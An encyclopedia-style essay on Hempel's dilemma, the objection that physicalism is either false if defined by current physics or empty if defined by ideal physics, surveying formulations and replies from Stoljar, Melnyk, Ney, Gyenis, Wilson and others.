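# Hempel's dilemma: why physicalism seems either false or empty

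## What physicalism claims and how the dilemma arises

Physicalism is the thesis that everything is physical or depends wholly on what is physical. The thesis covers rocks and magnetic fields, but also thoughts, pains, living things and courts of law, which do not seem physical at first. Hempel's dilemma is an objection to physicalism that concerns the meaning of "physical". If the word refers to whatever present-day physics describes, physicalism is probably false, since present-day physics is probably unfinished. If it refers to whatever some later, better physics will describe, nobody can yet tell what physicalists are asserting. The objection is named after the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who raised it against a rather different thesis.

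The physicalist outlook is much older than Hempel's dilemma. Democritus held in antiquity that everything is atoms and the void, and Hobbes and Gassendi revived a similar view shortly before Newton. The older name for this outlook is materialism. Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap, two members of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, introduced the word "physicalism" in the 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001), many philosophers now use the two words interchangeably. One reason to prefer the newer word is that materialists took everything to be matter, an inert stuff with shape and motion, but Newton's gravity is a force, which is not obviously matter in that sense. The thesis had to change because physics had changed, which hints at the dilemma.

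### What is physical, and how the rest must relate to it

Anyone who holds that everything is physical must explain two things. The first is what it takes for a thing or property to be physical (the condition), and the second is how everything else must be related to the physical things for the thesis to be true (the relation). Thales, who held that everything is water, likewise needed to explain what he meant by water and in what sense a horse is water.

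The best-known proposal about how everything else relates to the physical is that it supervenes on the physical. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. David Lewis illustrated this with a dot-matrix picture. The picture as a whole may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of a dot or a gap at each point of a grid, so two pictures cannot differ in symmetry without differing in some dot. If physicalism is true, the physical features of the world are like the dots, and any possible world that duplicated ours physically would duplicate it in every respect, including its minds and economies.

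Physicalism's traditional rival is dualism, the view that some mental things or properties are neither physical nor made up of anything physical. Substance dualists believe in non-physical things, such as souls. Property dualists believe that all things are physical but that some, such as human beings, have mental properties wholly distinct from their physical ones.

Supervenience alone does not separate physicalists from every dualist. In Kit Fine's example, facts about the set whose only member is Socrates supervene on facts about Socrates, yet a set is a very different kind of thing from a man. A dualist could likewise hold that minds are distinct from bodies but necessarily tied to them. Identity, on the other hand, is too strict a requirement. The United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit is probably not identical with any physical object, but that does not refute physicalism.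 Philosophers have therefore tried other relations, such as grounding, where one thing holds in virtue of another.

Hempel's dilemma is a problem about the dots in Lewis's picture. Whichever relation a physicalist chooses, something must be narrowly physical, meaning physical in its own right, as mass or charge presumably is, and not by depending on something else that is physical. Firt, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) make the general point in *Hempel's Dilemma* that for any account of how other facts relate to physics, there is a corresponding dilemma.

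Philosophers explain what is narrowly physical in two main ways. On the theory-based account, a property is physical if it is the sort that physical theory describes. On the object-based account, a property is physical if it is the sort that rocks, planets and their constituents have. The dilemma is a problem for the theory-based account.

### Hempel's target, and how it changed

Neurath's physicalism was a doctrine about language. Hempel understood it to claim that every statement has the same meaning as some statement of physics. Hempel criticised doctrines of this family at least twice.

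Hempel's subject in *Reduction: Ontological and Linguistic Facets* (1969) was mechanism, the view that living things are nothing more than complex physical and chemical systems. The word "dilemma" occurs there, in a passage that Firt and colleagues quote in a note. Hempel argued that restating mechanism as a claim about language makes it clear but loses its philosophical point, while leaving it as a claim about what organisms are makes it "seriously obscure and elusive". He added that every reductionist thesis about what exists has this difficulty. The difficulty he described does not depend on whether the physics is current or future.

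Hempel raised the problem that physics changes over time in his 1980 comments on Nelson Goodman's book *Ways of Worldmaking*. He considered the claim that the language of physics can serve as the single language of science, and asked, "The language of what physics is meant?" He ruled out eighteenth-century physics because it contains terms like "caloric fluid", a name for the fluid that supposedly made things hot, and using them rests on assumptions that scientists now reject. He also ruled out contemporary physics, since it too will change.

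Scholars disagree about how much of the other horn, which concerns future physics, comes from Hempel. Firt and colleagues write that he does not address future physics, and they trace that part to Tim Crane and D. H. Mellor a decade later. But they leave out the two sentences that follow their quotation from Hempel, which Daniel Stoljar includes in *Hempel's Dilemma*. There Hempel adds that physicalism seems to require a language for "a true theory of all physical phenomena", and that it is quite unclear what a physical phenomenon is. So he does consider something like an ideal physics, but he objects that its subject matter has no clear definition, not that its contents are unknown. Gyenis (2025) also reads the text this way in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*. Herbert Feigl did raise the worry about an unknown future physics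 in 1969. In a passage that Firt and colleagues also quote, he wrote that the physics at the end of the unifying programme might have to be very different from the physics of his day, which made the thesis "inevitably vague".

On Stoljar's reading, the familiar dilemma is part of a larger one that Hempel posed in 1969. If philosophers formulate physicalism in linguistic terms, they must say which language of physics they mean. If they don't, then in Hempel's view they cannot make the thesis clear. This would explain why Hempel thought the definition had to come from physical theory. Stoljar's reading goes further than the 1969 passage, where Hempel objects that the linguistic formulation misses the point.

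Few physicalists today hold Neurath's doctrine, but Hellman (1985), in *Determination and logical truth*, raised the same problem for physicalism as a thesis about what exists. Current physics, he wrote, is "surely incomplete (even in its ontology) as well as inaccurate (in its laws)". Physicalist principles based on current physics are therefore probably false, while those not based on it are hard to interpret, because they rely on a physics that does not exist and nobody has a general criterion of the physical that is independent of physical theory. Hellman was defending physicalism, and he presented this as an objection its defenders had to answer.

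In *There is No Question of Physicalism* (1990), Crane and Mellor examine, but do not defend, the idea that a science is physical if it reduces in principle to physics. If "physics" means present physics, then any future extension of physics will fail to be physical, as though physics were already complete. If it means future physics, nobody can say which sciences are physical before knowing which of them that physics must cover, which is what the principle was meant to settle. According to Jalloh's *The nature of the physical and the meaning of physicalism* (2023), Andrew Melnyk named the problem after Hempel in 1997.

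Crane (1993), in *Reply to Pettit*, later put the dilemma more loosely, saying that physicalism is clearly false if "physical" is taken in a very restrictive sense and almost empty if it is taken in a very broad one. This version also bears on the question about the relation. Philip Pettit had proposed that microphysical entities make up everything and microphysical laws govern everything. Crane answered that a non-physicalist could accept the claim about composition, since a person may have only physical parts and still have irreducible mental properties. He also retracted an earlier view, granting that whether there are immaterial minds without parts is a real question after all.

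### The argument in three premises

Stoljar sets the argument out so that one can check each step. In slightly different words:

- **H1.** If physical properties are by definition those that current physics describes, physicalism is false.
- **H2.** If physical properties are by definition those that an ideal physics describes, nobody knows what physicalism amounts to.
- **H3.** Physical properties are by definition either those that current physics describes or those that an ideal physics describes.
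- **Conclusion.** Either physicalism is false or nobody knows what it amounts to.

Premise H1 concerns the definition based on current physics, and H2 the definition based on future physics. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is odd. Hobbes defended physicalism and Descartes denied it, and it would be surprising if they weren't disagreeing about a substantive question. Stoljar takes this as a reason to suspect one of the premises.

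The argument for H1 is that current physics is incomplete. A later theory might describe some property F that is missing from today's list. Nobody knows what F would be like, so it need not be ghostly. Under the current-physics definition, F is not physical. Physicalists can accept non-physical properties, such as the beauty of Venice, as long as they depend on physical ones. But if F does not depend on anything on today's list, physicalism so defined is false, because something exists that is neither physical nor dependent on the physical.

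Stoljar builds this independence into what he means by "not being on the list", but it is an extra assumption. Physicists might have the right inventory of basic properties but have failed to work out what those properties add up to, or have a law slightly wrong. Neither error would make physicalism false. H1 is true only if the inventory is missing something at the most basic level, which is why Hellman's parenthesis about ontology matters. Gyenis argues for such gaps from the pessimistic induction, the inference that today's theories are probably false because most past theories turned out to be false. But an induction supports only "very likely false", which is weaker than H1 as it stands.

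For H2, Stoljar imagines that inquiry reaches its limit in 3027, with a theory that describes properties F, G and H. On the future-physics definition, physicalism is then the thesis that everything depends on F, G and H. Anyone can state that thesis today without knowing what those properties are. Gareth Evans made a similar point by introducing the name "Julius" for whoever invented the zip. People can use the name correctly without knowing who Julius was. Someone who doesn't know what F, G and H are has no grounds for believing or doubting physicalism, or even for thinking it likely.

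H3 gets much less attention. Stoljar observes that the standard replies to the dilemma tend to grant it, and he suspects that people mistake it for a truth of logic. Hellman's wording makes this mistake easy, because nobody could deny that physicalists either rely on current physics or do not. But "not current" is a much wider category than "ideal". Nineteenth-century physics is not current, and a physicalism based on it would be intelligible, if false. The argument requires the alternative to current physics to be ideal physics, because that is the only case in which we don't know what the theory contains.

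### What "empty" can mean

Critics mean several different things when they call physicalism empty or trivial. Asking what "ideal physics" means makes these complaints easier to tell apart.

Ideal physics could mean the theory that accounts for everything there is. Physicalism is then true by definition, as Gyenis points out, because the theory includes whatever exists, even souls. A physicalist can avoid this by saying that ideal physics is the complete theory of physical things only. The thesis then has some content again, because it is false if there are souls, which the theory would leave out. But the definition is now circular, since it uses the notion of the physical to pick out the theory that was supposed to explain that notion. This is close to what troubled Hempel in 1980, and Crane and Mellor's complaint is a version of it.

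The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the reply that this circularity is a problem only for a reductive analysis, one that explains the physical in entirely different terms, and that people understand many concepts they cannot analyse. Thales should be able to convey what he means by water, but he need not analyse the concept. This reply is fair, but a circular account gives little help when people already disagree about whether something is physical, as they do about the mind.

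Finally, "ideal physics" could mean whatever theory physicists eventually arrive at. This reading makes physicalism neither circular nor true by definition, but it leaves the content of the thesis unknown, which is the charge in H2. It also allows minds to become physical by relabelling. Alyssa Ney has imagined physicists in the year 3000 who find that they must add irreducible mental entities to their theory. Those entities would then count as physical, and physicalism could be true in just the situation that a dualist describes. Physicalists today mean instead that minds depend on physical things without being among the basic ones, and, as Gyenis notes, nothing guarantees that the future meaning of the thesis will match that intention.

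The linguist Noam Chomsky is the best-known source of the relabelling worry. History partly supports him, since the word "physical" was extended to include gravity and electromagnetism, which had no place in a world of bodies that push one another by contact. If the word covers whatever scientists come to understand, then "the mind is physical" is little more than a prediction that scientists will come to understand the mind. Firt and colleagues summarise the challenge as the charge that physicalism is vacuous because the concept of the physical lacks content. Chomsky does not conclude that brain research is a mistake, and he is willing to treat the mental as the neurophysiological at a higher level, as a guide to inquiry. More contentiously, he holds that human beings cannot grasp what physics since Newton describes. Firt and colleagues report Daniel Dennett's reply that Chomsky gives no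 basis for placing the limits of our understanding there.

Ignorance and relabelling are separate problems. Learning the physics of 3027 tomorrow would end the ignorance, but the relabelling would be just as troubling if that physics contained basic mental properties.

### Impetus, and the case against H3

Stoljar himself objects to H3. The medieval philosopher Jean Buridan held that a thrower gives a stone impetus, a power that keeps it moving after it leaves the hand and weakens as air and gravity work against it. Nothing has impetus in Buridan's sense. Yet impetus is surely a physical property, and physicalism would be true in a world that impetus physics described completely. Current physics has no term for impetus, and an ideal physics, being true, will not attribute it to anything. So impetus is physical on neither definition, and H3, which allows only those two, is false.

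Nobody knows what ideal physics contains, so it might include impetus. If it does, any physical property that happens to have no instances would serve as the example instead. The problem arises because current physics and ideal physics are both particular theories. For any particular theory, there could be another that is equally physical but includes different properties.

Stoljar considers several repairs. One is to count as physical whatever appears in any physical theory that anyone ever formulates. But if Neanderthals had won out over modern humans and never developed science, mass would then not have been physical, which is silly. Another is to count whatever could be defined in the vocabulary of current physics, but this assumes that today's vocabulary can express every possible physical theory. A third, popular repair is to count a property as physical if it is sufficiently similar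 to those in current physics. Its defenders must then explain in what respect impetus resembles charge, which raises the original question again.

A defender of the dilemma might answer that impetus is irrelevant, because physicalism is a claim about the actual world, where nothing has impetus, and a definition that misclassifies only absent properties could still classify the present ones correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that whether a physical theory is true depends on how the world happens to be, while whether a property is physical does not. This seems right as a point about definitions, but it is less useful to a physicalist who wants to know whether a newly discovered property of this world counts for or against physicalism. That person still needs a criterion, and the failure of H3 does not supply one.

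### What kind of theory is a physical theory?

Stoljar suggests defining physical properties by a kind of theory rather than by particular theories. A property is physical if it figures in a theory of the physical kind, whether or not the theory is true and whether or not anyone has thought of it. Impetus therefore qualifies, and so does mass in the world of the triumphant Neanderthals. Stoljar concedes that it is exceedingly difficult to say which theories are of the physical kind. The natural answer, that they are the theories about physical things, requires identifying the physical things first. This raises Hempel's difficulty with "physical phenomena" again, even though the definition doesn't mention current or future physics.

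Philosophers could instead define the physical by examples such as rocks and planets, rather than by theories, which would also make H3 false. The standard worry is panpsychism, in this case the view that all the physical objects around us are conscious. If that were so, consciousness would belong to the paradigm objects and would be physical by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a risk of every definition by example. For example, anyone who explains "red" by pointing to blood assumes that blood is red.

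Another suggestion is that physical theories are united by family resemblance. Common-sense physics, impetus theory, Descartes's mechanics, Newton's physics and quantum mechanics may overlap in their concepts and methods even if no single feature is common to them all. But a theory with basic mental properties might also overlap with them enough to count as physical if it grew out of quantum mechanics by ordinary scientific methods, so basic mental properties could still be relabelled as physical.

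Some philosophers look for a more definite criterion for being physical. Agustín Vicente proposed in 2011 that physical changes are caused only by forces that conserve energy, momentum and charge. Jalloh objects that Galileo's theory of motion did not include forces and that a future physics might conserve something else. Jalloh instead defines something as physical if physical quantities can describe it, where a physical quantity has a certain kind of scale and a dimension that rests on possible measurement. This definition still works well when theories change. How the definition classifies a basic mental property depends on whether such a property could have a scale and a dimension of its own.

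Structuralists give the most precise answer, defining a physical theory as one that uses only a restricted vocabulary. In 1927, Bertrand Russell allowed only the terms of logic and mathematics. More recent philosophers, including David Chalmers and Philip Goff, also allow talk of causes and laws. This vocabulary is topic-neutral, meaning that it belongs to no particular subject. If every theory in physics, past or future, describes the world only in such terms, physicalists can state their thesis now, without waiting for future physics, as the claim that everything depends on properties this vocabulary can express.

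Stoljar objected in 2020 that physicists' theories are about mass, energy, electrons and protons, and that these terms do not seem topic-neutral. A structuralist has to hold that everything these terms convey can be expressed in terms of mathematics, causes and laws, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as too ambitious. The claim is more plausible for physicists' mathematical models. A model of a planet's orbit may well be purely mathematical structure. But physicalism is a thesis about the planet itself, and it takes further argument to show that the planet is purely mathematical structure too.

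The restriction may also be too weak. Suppose souls existed and acted on brains according to precise laws. Someone could write down the equations and specify what causes what using only the approved vocabulary. The theory of souls would then be a physical theory, and souls would be physical, unless the structuralist adds that souls have some further nature that the equations don't describe.

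## Defining the physical by the physics we have

On the simplest definition, the physical is whatever today's physicists describe. Defenders of this definition must answer premise H1, that physicalism so defined is false because current physics is incomplete. They can argue that current physics is less flawed than critics suppose, or that its flaws don't undermine physicalism. How well either reply works depends on why the critic distrusts current physics.

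### Two reasons to distrust current physics

Buzaglo (2024) argues in *Two construals of Hempel's dilemma* that critics have given two different reasons for doubting current physics. One is the pessimistic induction, proposed by Larry Laudan in 1981, which infers from the failure of past theories that today's will probably fail too. It takes no account of what today's theories say or how well they are doing. Physics has looked nearly finished before. In 1903 Albert Michelson called the chance that new discoveries would supplant the fundamental laws "exceedingly remote", a remark that, according to Firt and colleagues, he came to regret.

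The other reason is that current physics has particular unsolved problems. Ney (2020), in *The Fundamentality of Physics*, mentions dark matter, which supposedly makes up 85% of the mass in the universe and whose nature nobody knows. Physicists also lack a quantum theory of gravity, and the main approaches differ even on whether the basic ingredients are strings, spin foams or causal sets. Problems like these cast doubt on only some parts of physics.

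The two reasons also raise different problems for defining the physical by future physics. If the pessimistic induction is sound, it applies to the physics of 2300 as much as to today's, and Buzaglo points out that the dilemma may then have only one horn. If today's physics merely has unsolved problems, a repaired version would probably still include electrons, magnetic fields and a wave function, or something close to them, so its contents would not be a complete mystery. The remaining worry would be that the repaired physics might include minds among the basic ingredients of the world.

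### Brains as ordinary matter

J. J. C. Smart, an Australian philosopher who argued that mental states are brain states, replied to the dilemma in 1978. In the passage that Buzaglo quotes, Smart reasons that if the mind is the brain, and the brain is a net of nerve cells, then physics is relevant to the mind only through the biochemistry and biophysics of those cells. Nerve cells are ordinary matter, which physicists understand very well, so Smart concludes that we will learn nothing important about the mind from revolutions in the physics of black holes or the early universe. David Lewis and Peter Bokulich later defended versions of the same reply.

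Smart's reply works at most against the list of unsolved problems, not against the pessimistic induction, which also applies to theories that seem settled. The physics of ordinary matter seemed fairly settled in Michelson's day too, and quantum mechanics then replaced much of it.

Firt and colleagues think that the reply fails even against the unsolved problems, because one of them may involve the mind. In quantum mechanics a system can be in a superposition, a combination of states that correspond to different measurement results. The theory's basic equation implies that a device measuring the system will also enter a superposition, but experimenters always find one definite result. The standard theory therefore adds a rule, the projection postulate, by which the state jumps to a single result on measurement. Physicists disagree about what this jump is and what triggers it, which is known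 as the measurement problem. Firt and colleagues read John von Neumann's 1932 formulation as justifying the rule by the mental states of the observer at the end of the chain of measurement. They also cite more recent conjectures that minds trigger the jump, or that superpositions in the brain help to explain consciousness. They conclude that nobody knows whether a better understanding of quantum mechanics will matter to the philosophy of mind.

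Gyenis disputes the history and the physics. He reports that von Neumann's book never uses the words "mind", "mental" or "consciousness", and even the recent defenders of the idea that minds trigger the jump admit that most people now dismiss it. Other interpretations of quantum mechanics, such as David Bohm's, make the same predictions without giving observers a special role, so the evidence doesn't force physicists to put minds into the theory. This doesn't rule out the possibility that Firt and colleagues describe, and Smart's claim that no revolution in physics could matter was too strong. But a possibility that few physicists take seriously is a poor reason to think physicalism about the mind is false. Smart could say instead that such a revolution will probably not matter, which would weaken his position very little.

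A more serious limitation is that Smart's reply protects only physicalism about the mind. Physicalism is a thesis about everything, so if dark matter turns out to consist of something absent from current physics, physicalism defined by current physics is false, however well physicists understand neurons. Smart also assumes from the start that the mind is the brain, so his reply can reassure someone who already believes this but gives a dualist no reason to believe it.

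### Accepting a theory that is probably false

Andrew Melnyk (1997), in *How to keep the 'physical' in physicalism*, grants that physicalism defined by current physics may well be improbable, but argues that one can accept it anyway. On his view, accepting a scientific hypothesis requires only considering it more probable than its relevant rivals, even if its probability is low. Scientists who know the history of their subject accept their best theories in this way, and Melnyk sees no reason to hold physicalists to a higher standard.

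The argument then depends on what counts as a relevant rival. Crook and Gillett (2001), in *Why Physics Alone Cannot Define the 'Physical'*, quote Melnyk's definition. A hypothesis and its rival must share many theoretical goals, neither may supervene on the other, and someone must actually have formulated the rival. An unknown future physics fails the last condition. According to Witmer's review of Melnyk's 2003 book *A Physicalist Manifesto*, the remaining rivals are dualism, the view that physicalism is true of everything except the mind, and a pluralism on which no science covers everything.

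For example, suppose a philosopher gives physicalism, defined by current physics, a probability of 0.10, dualism 0.04 and pluralism 0.03. The other 0.83 goes to no rival theory, but to the possibility that the truth is something nobody has thought of yet. This philosopher thinks physicalism is nine times as likely to be false as true, but accepts it in Melnyk's sense because it is more probable than either rival.

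Melnyk doesn't insist that the figure is this low. In *From Materialism to Physicalism* he notes that current physics has more and better evidence behind it than past physics had, so it may not be improbable once all the evidence is in. He also accepts the awkward consequence that Hobbes, who had no notion of current physics, was not a physicalist, although his materialism had much in common with physicalism. Witmer (2016) quotes him on this in *Physicality for Physicalists*.

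In the review, Witmer asks what someone in this position thinks *is* likely to be true. The philosopher in the example can only answer "something nobody has formulated", which is honest but makes physicalism a weak premise for any further argument. It may also be likely that minds depend on something non-mental in most of those unformulated theories, but that is a different thesis from the one Melnyk defines, and it needs a different account of what physicalists believe.

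Crook and Gillett argue that the list of rivals should include a hypothesis they call P+, on which the basic entities are those of current physics plus at least one that physicists have not yet discovered. P+ is meant to achieve the same goals as physicalism, and they have formulated it in at least as much detail as the versions of dualism that Melnyk counts as rivals. Given how often physicists have found new particles and forces, P+ also seems more likely than the claim that they have already found all the basic entities. In the invented example, P+ might account for 0.30 of the 0.83, well above physicalism's 0.10. By Melnyk's own test, we should then not accept physicalism defined by current physics.

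Crook and Gillett consider the objection that P+ cannot be the more probable of the two, since adding a claim to a hypothesis never makes it more likely. They answer that P+ is more likely given the history of science. This answer fails, because the rule about added claims holds whatever the background evidence. They would do better to answer that the rule doesn't apply, because P+ is not physicalism with an extra claim attached. Physicalism defined by current physics implies that the current entities are the *only* basic ones, and P+ is incompatible with this.

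Melnyk could reply that P+ explains nothing, because it doesn't specify what the extra entity does. Crook and Gillett add that a comparison of probabilities should hold only when the rivals are otherwise equal, which lends this reply some support. Melnyk could also widen the definition to cover entities relevantly similar to those in current physics, and he does allow for a "modest extension" of current physics. Crook and Gillett ask whether a basic mental entity, posited in some interpretation of quantum mechanics, would be similar enough. Current physics doesn't settle that, so the physicalist would need some wider notion of the physical. Their objection counts against the definition more than against physicalism itself, since few dualists would see the discovery of one more particle as support for their view.

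A physicist's blog post, *What Are The Error Bars On That?* (2010), raises a different problem. General relativity, which describes gravity, and the Standard Model, which describes the known particles, are inconsistent. They cannot both be true, so the probability that both are true is zero, which is not higher than the probability of any rival. Physics had a similar problem around 1900, when Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism was inconsistent with Newton's mechanics. The post adds that even the Standard Model alone has probability zero if one takes it to include exact values for quantities such as the electron's charge, because the best measured value will almost certainly differ slightly from the true one.

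The objection about exact values is easy to answer. Physicists report a range for each quantity, and the claim that the true value lies within that range can be very probable. The inconsistency is harder to answer, but it affects the laws of current physics more directly than its list of what exists. Two theories can contradict each other about how mass behaves even though mass exists. *In Defense Of A Realization Formulation Of Physicalism* (Melnyk 2016) defines the narrowly physical as what the vocabulary of more or less current physics can express, and a vocabulary cannot be inconsistent in the way two theories can. However, Melnyk's account of how minds depend on the physical also requires that the laws of physics hold. If these are the laws in today's textbooks, the inconsistency is a problem again, and if they are the true laws, whatever those are, we again do not know part of what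 the thesis claims.

The blog post recommends calling each theory a good approximation within its own range. A commenter objects that an entity cannot be approximately there, and the physicist answers that atoms pictured as little billiard balls were approximately there. This answer is reasonable for atoms, which turned out to have parts, but it doesn't help with caloric fluid, which doesn't exist. That is a problem for physicalism because, unlike a prediction, it depends on which things exist.

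### Asking less of physics

The trouble comes from assuming that physics must be complete, and Ney drops that assumption. Neurath and Carnap wanted to use the language of physics to unify the sciences. They needed a physics that already existed, but it could be imperfect as long as it was the best language available for the purpose. Ney thinks present-day physicalists are in the same position, and proposes that physicalism should claim only that current physics is superior to the other sciences in certain respects. Its explanations cover more phenomena, go further into what things are made of, and are more precise. Another science may still explain a particular fact better. In Hilary Putnam's example, the shape and rigidity of a square peg explain why it won't fit into a round hole better than an account of its particles would.

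Ney also argues that nobody has good reason to expect a complete physics. Past success in explaining things physically does not support the claim that physics will explain everything, because "everything" is not a kind whose members resemble one another the way ravens do. The approximate truth of current physics is also enough to explain those successes.

The claim of superiority is plausible despite the pessimistic induction and the list of unsolved problems, since a flawed theory can still be the best one available. But many dualists could accept it. Someone who believes that pains are basic, non-physical features of the world can agree that no other science is as broad, deep or precise as physics. Ney excludes dualism by adding an attitude. Physicalists are disposed to commit themselves to the things that the best current physical theories posit, to withhold commitment from things they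 think current physics won't explain, and to expect physics to keep improving.

The idea that physicalism is an attitude goes back to Bas van Fraassen, who used it as a criticism. Whenever physicists gave up a supposed mark of matter, such as solidity or action by contact, materialists gave it up too and still called themselves materialists. *Physicalism as an empirical hypothesis* summarises his conclusion that materialism rules out no theory and is therefore a stance of deference to science, which its holders mistake for a claim. Ney turned this into a defence in *Physicalism as an attitude* (2008), which describes physicalism as an oath to decide what exists solely by what current physics posits. An oath cannot be true, false or trivial, so neither horn of the dilemma applies to it.

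An oath cannot contradict dualism either, which is a problem if physicalists and dualists are supposed to disagree. It also allows the mental to be relabelled as physical. If physicists one day added basic minds to their theory, anyone who kept the oath would have to accept them and would still be a physicalist.

The attitude also needs justification, or it is just a preference. Firt and colleagues note that someone who knows the flaws of current physics has less reason to commit to it. In *The Fundamentality of Physics*, Ney responds that many large-scale features of living things have already been explained physically, so it is reasonable to expect the rest to be as well. Ney concedes that this induction doesn't extend to phenomena unlike any that physicists have explained so far, but argues that physics is still the best place to start.

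This is a good reason to look for a physical explanation of consciousness, but a much weaker reason to refuse to believe in whatever physics fails to explain. That refusal is the part of the attitude that dualists reject. If consciousness is unlike anything explained so far, as many dualists hold, the record doesn't settle whether it is physical. A physicalist could insist that consciousness is like the earlier cases, but that would be a claim about the world, not just an attitude. Ney describes the link between the superiority of physics and this refusal as work in progress.

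### Keeping the distinctions and dropping the inventory

Gyenis keeps physicalism as a claim that could be true or false, but changes what it is about. His version compares theories by their ability to distinguish parts of the world, not by the things they posit. For example, thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, gives identical descriptions of two boxes of gas with the same pressure, temperature and volume. Statistical mechanics, which describes the molecules, distinguishes the boxes because their molecules move differently. It also distinguishes any two boxes that thermodynamics does.

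Gyenis makes this precise using regions of space and time. A region's empirical content, according to a theory, is the set of the theory's descriptions that fit what people can observe there, to the accuracy the theory allows. One theory supervenes on another when any two regions that differ in content according to the first also differ in content according to the second. His physicalism is the thesis that the current special sciences, including psychology, supervene on current physics and will also supervene on future physics.

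The claim about future physics follows from two other claims, even though it concerns a theory nobody has seen. In the invented example below, each row gives one theory's descriptions of four regions. If a description appears twice in the same row, the theory does not distinguish between those regions.

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | pain | pain | no pain | no pain |
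| Current physics | A | B | C | C |
| Future physics | P | Q | R | S |

Psychology separates regions 1 and 2 from regions 3 and 4. Current physics does too, and it also separates 1 from 2, so psychology supervenes on current physics. Future physics keeps all of these distinctions and adds one between 3 and 4, so current physics supervenes on future physics. Psychology therefore supervenes on future physics, because a theory that keeps every distinction in the second row must keep every distinction in the first. The last two rows share no letters, which represents a complete change in what physicists think exists. If future physics gave regions 1 and 3 the same description, it would lose a distinction that current physics draws, and the argument would fail.

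Gyenis defends the step from psychology to current physics by imagining two women in separate rooms who hear the same question over a loudspeaker. If one answers "yes" and the other "no", their voices move the air differently, and current physics can be used to distinguish the two motions. He argues that every method of measurement in psychology likewise relies on differences that physics can be used to distinguish. He defends the step from current to future physics with an optimistic induction. Later physics has so far kept the distinctions that earlier physics successfully drew, and physicists are unlikely to abandon a theory that lets them draw a distinction unless another accepted theory lets them draw it too. This is compatible with the pessimistic induction, because later physics may drop the entities of earlier theories but keep the distinctions.

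Gyenis acknowledges that the historical premise needs more defence than he gives it, but the obvious counterexamples are weak. In the early twentieth century, for example, René Blondlot believed he could detect a new radiation, N-rays, and later physicists stopped distinguishing places with N-rays from places without them. But Blondlot could no longer detect the rays as soon as a visitor introduced simple precautions against bias, so the distinction that physicists dropped was not a successful one.

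The proposal also works even if current theories are inconsistent with each other. Gyenis treats current physics as a collection of theories and requires only that at least one of them draws each distinction. General relativity can distinguish large regions and quantum mechanics small ones, and nobody has to believe that both are true.

The thesis is not an account of what exists. Gyenis does not define "physical" and says that his thesis is not metaphysical. He grants that it is logically compatible with dualism, but he thinks one should have little confidence in a mental difference between two regions that no current theory can detect. That counts against a dualist who believes in such differences between actual regions. Other dualists hold that pain is a distinct, non-physical property that laws of nature tie to certain brain states. On their view, every actual difference in pain comes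 with a physical difference, so psychology supervenes on physics as Gyenis says.

The thesis may also be too easy to satisfy. Any two actual rooms probably differ in the position of some molecule, and if current physics distinguishes every pair of actual regions, then every theory supervenes on it, whatever its subject. A stronger version would also compare possible regions, including ones that match exactly in their physics. Physicalists and dualists would disagree about this version, which Gyenis leaves for later work.

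## Defining the physical by future physics or by the absence of mind

Suppose the final theory of physics includes experience among the basic properties of the world, alongside mass and charge. Experience would then not be made up of anything simpler, and the other basic properties would not explain why it exists. Many dualists already believe something like this. But on the future-physics definition, anything the final theory describes is physical, so the discovery could count as support for physicalism.

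This is Chomsky's relabelling worry in its sharpest form, and it applies to David Chalmers, who believes that experience is basic and obeys laws, as mass does. Chalmers calls this dualism naturalistic because, in words Witmer quotes, everything follows from "a network of basic properties and laws". If the final theory contained his laws, the future-physics definition would make him a physicalist.

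### What makes a future theory physics

One way to avoid this result is to say more about what physics is. Poland (1983), in *Problems and Prospects for the Physicalist Program in Science*, rejects the idea that physics is whatever physicists do, because who counts as a physicist may depend on how a university is organised. That definition would also let physicalists protect their thesis from any discovery by adding the discovery to physics. Poland therefore looks for a principle that fixes the subject matter and questions of physics in advance but leaves the answers open.

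In the version Witmer quotes from Poland's 1994 book, physicists look for the smallest set of basic objects, attributes and principles that will account for space-time and for the composition, dynamics and interactions of everything in it. The basic magnitudes must be defined in every region of space-time. Social events interest a physicist only as things that take up space and involve causal processes.

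This may not keep experience off the list. Witmer imagines ghosts that exist in space-time but never affect anything we would ordinarily call physical. Their mental states might have a composition, a dynamics and interactions, so a theory of ghosts would seem to be part of physics. Witmer suggests that Poland had only mechanical events in mind, such as movements and collisions, which these ghosts would not help explain. But a basic mental force that moved people's limbs would explain some movements, and physicists would have to include it. Requiring magnitudes to be defined everywhere does not help either, since experience could have the value zero wherever there are no brains. Poland conceded in 1983 that it was unclear whether the principle could definitively exclude mental states, and saw this as a threat to the reasons for being a physicalist.

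Janice Dowell built on Poland's account in 2006 but accepted what had worried Poland. According to Davies (2023), in *Let's Get 'Physical'*, Dowell takes the ideal physical theory to be the complete scientific account of the world's most basic elements. Physicalism then has some content, since it would be false if, for example, one of those elements behaved too erratically for any scientific theory to cover. But Witmer reports that Dowell refuses to add any condition that would stop basic mental properties from counting as physical, so experience could be physical if it fitted into a theory scientists could test. Davies objects that the definition also lets in theories like Aristotle's, which explain events by their purposes.

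Dowell's thesis is a substantive claim, roughly that science can investigate the world's basic level. But Chalmers could accept it, so a physicalist who wants to disagree with him needs a stronger thesis.

### Excluding basic minds

In 2006, Jessica Wilson proposed that physical entities are those that fundamental physics treats, provided that they are not fundamentally mental. She calls this proviso the "no fundamental mentality" constraint. McLaughlin (2024), in *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence*, explains that the physics in question is the completed physics that is true of our world, and that a mental feature does not become physical just because this physics posits it.

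Mass satisfies both parts of Wilson's definition. Basic experience satisfies only the part about physics, so it is not physical in the world of the final theory described above. Since it doesn't depend on anything physical either, physicalism is false in that world and dualism is true. Physicalists who accept the definition are therefore making a prediction that could turn out false, even though nobody knows what else the final theory will contain.

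According to Ryan's *Going Mental* (2024), Wilson answers the worry that the exclusion is ad hoc by arguing that it preserves the historical meaning of physicalism as the descendant of materialism. This reply has some force, because the materialists whom van Fraassen criticised kept denying that minds are basic even as they gave up one supposed mark of matter after another. Wilson also argues that the exclusion extends to moral agency, free will and aesthetic response. These are plausibly constituted in part by mentality, so physicalism would be false if any of them were basic.

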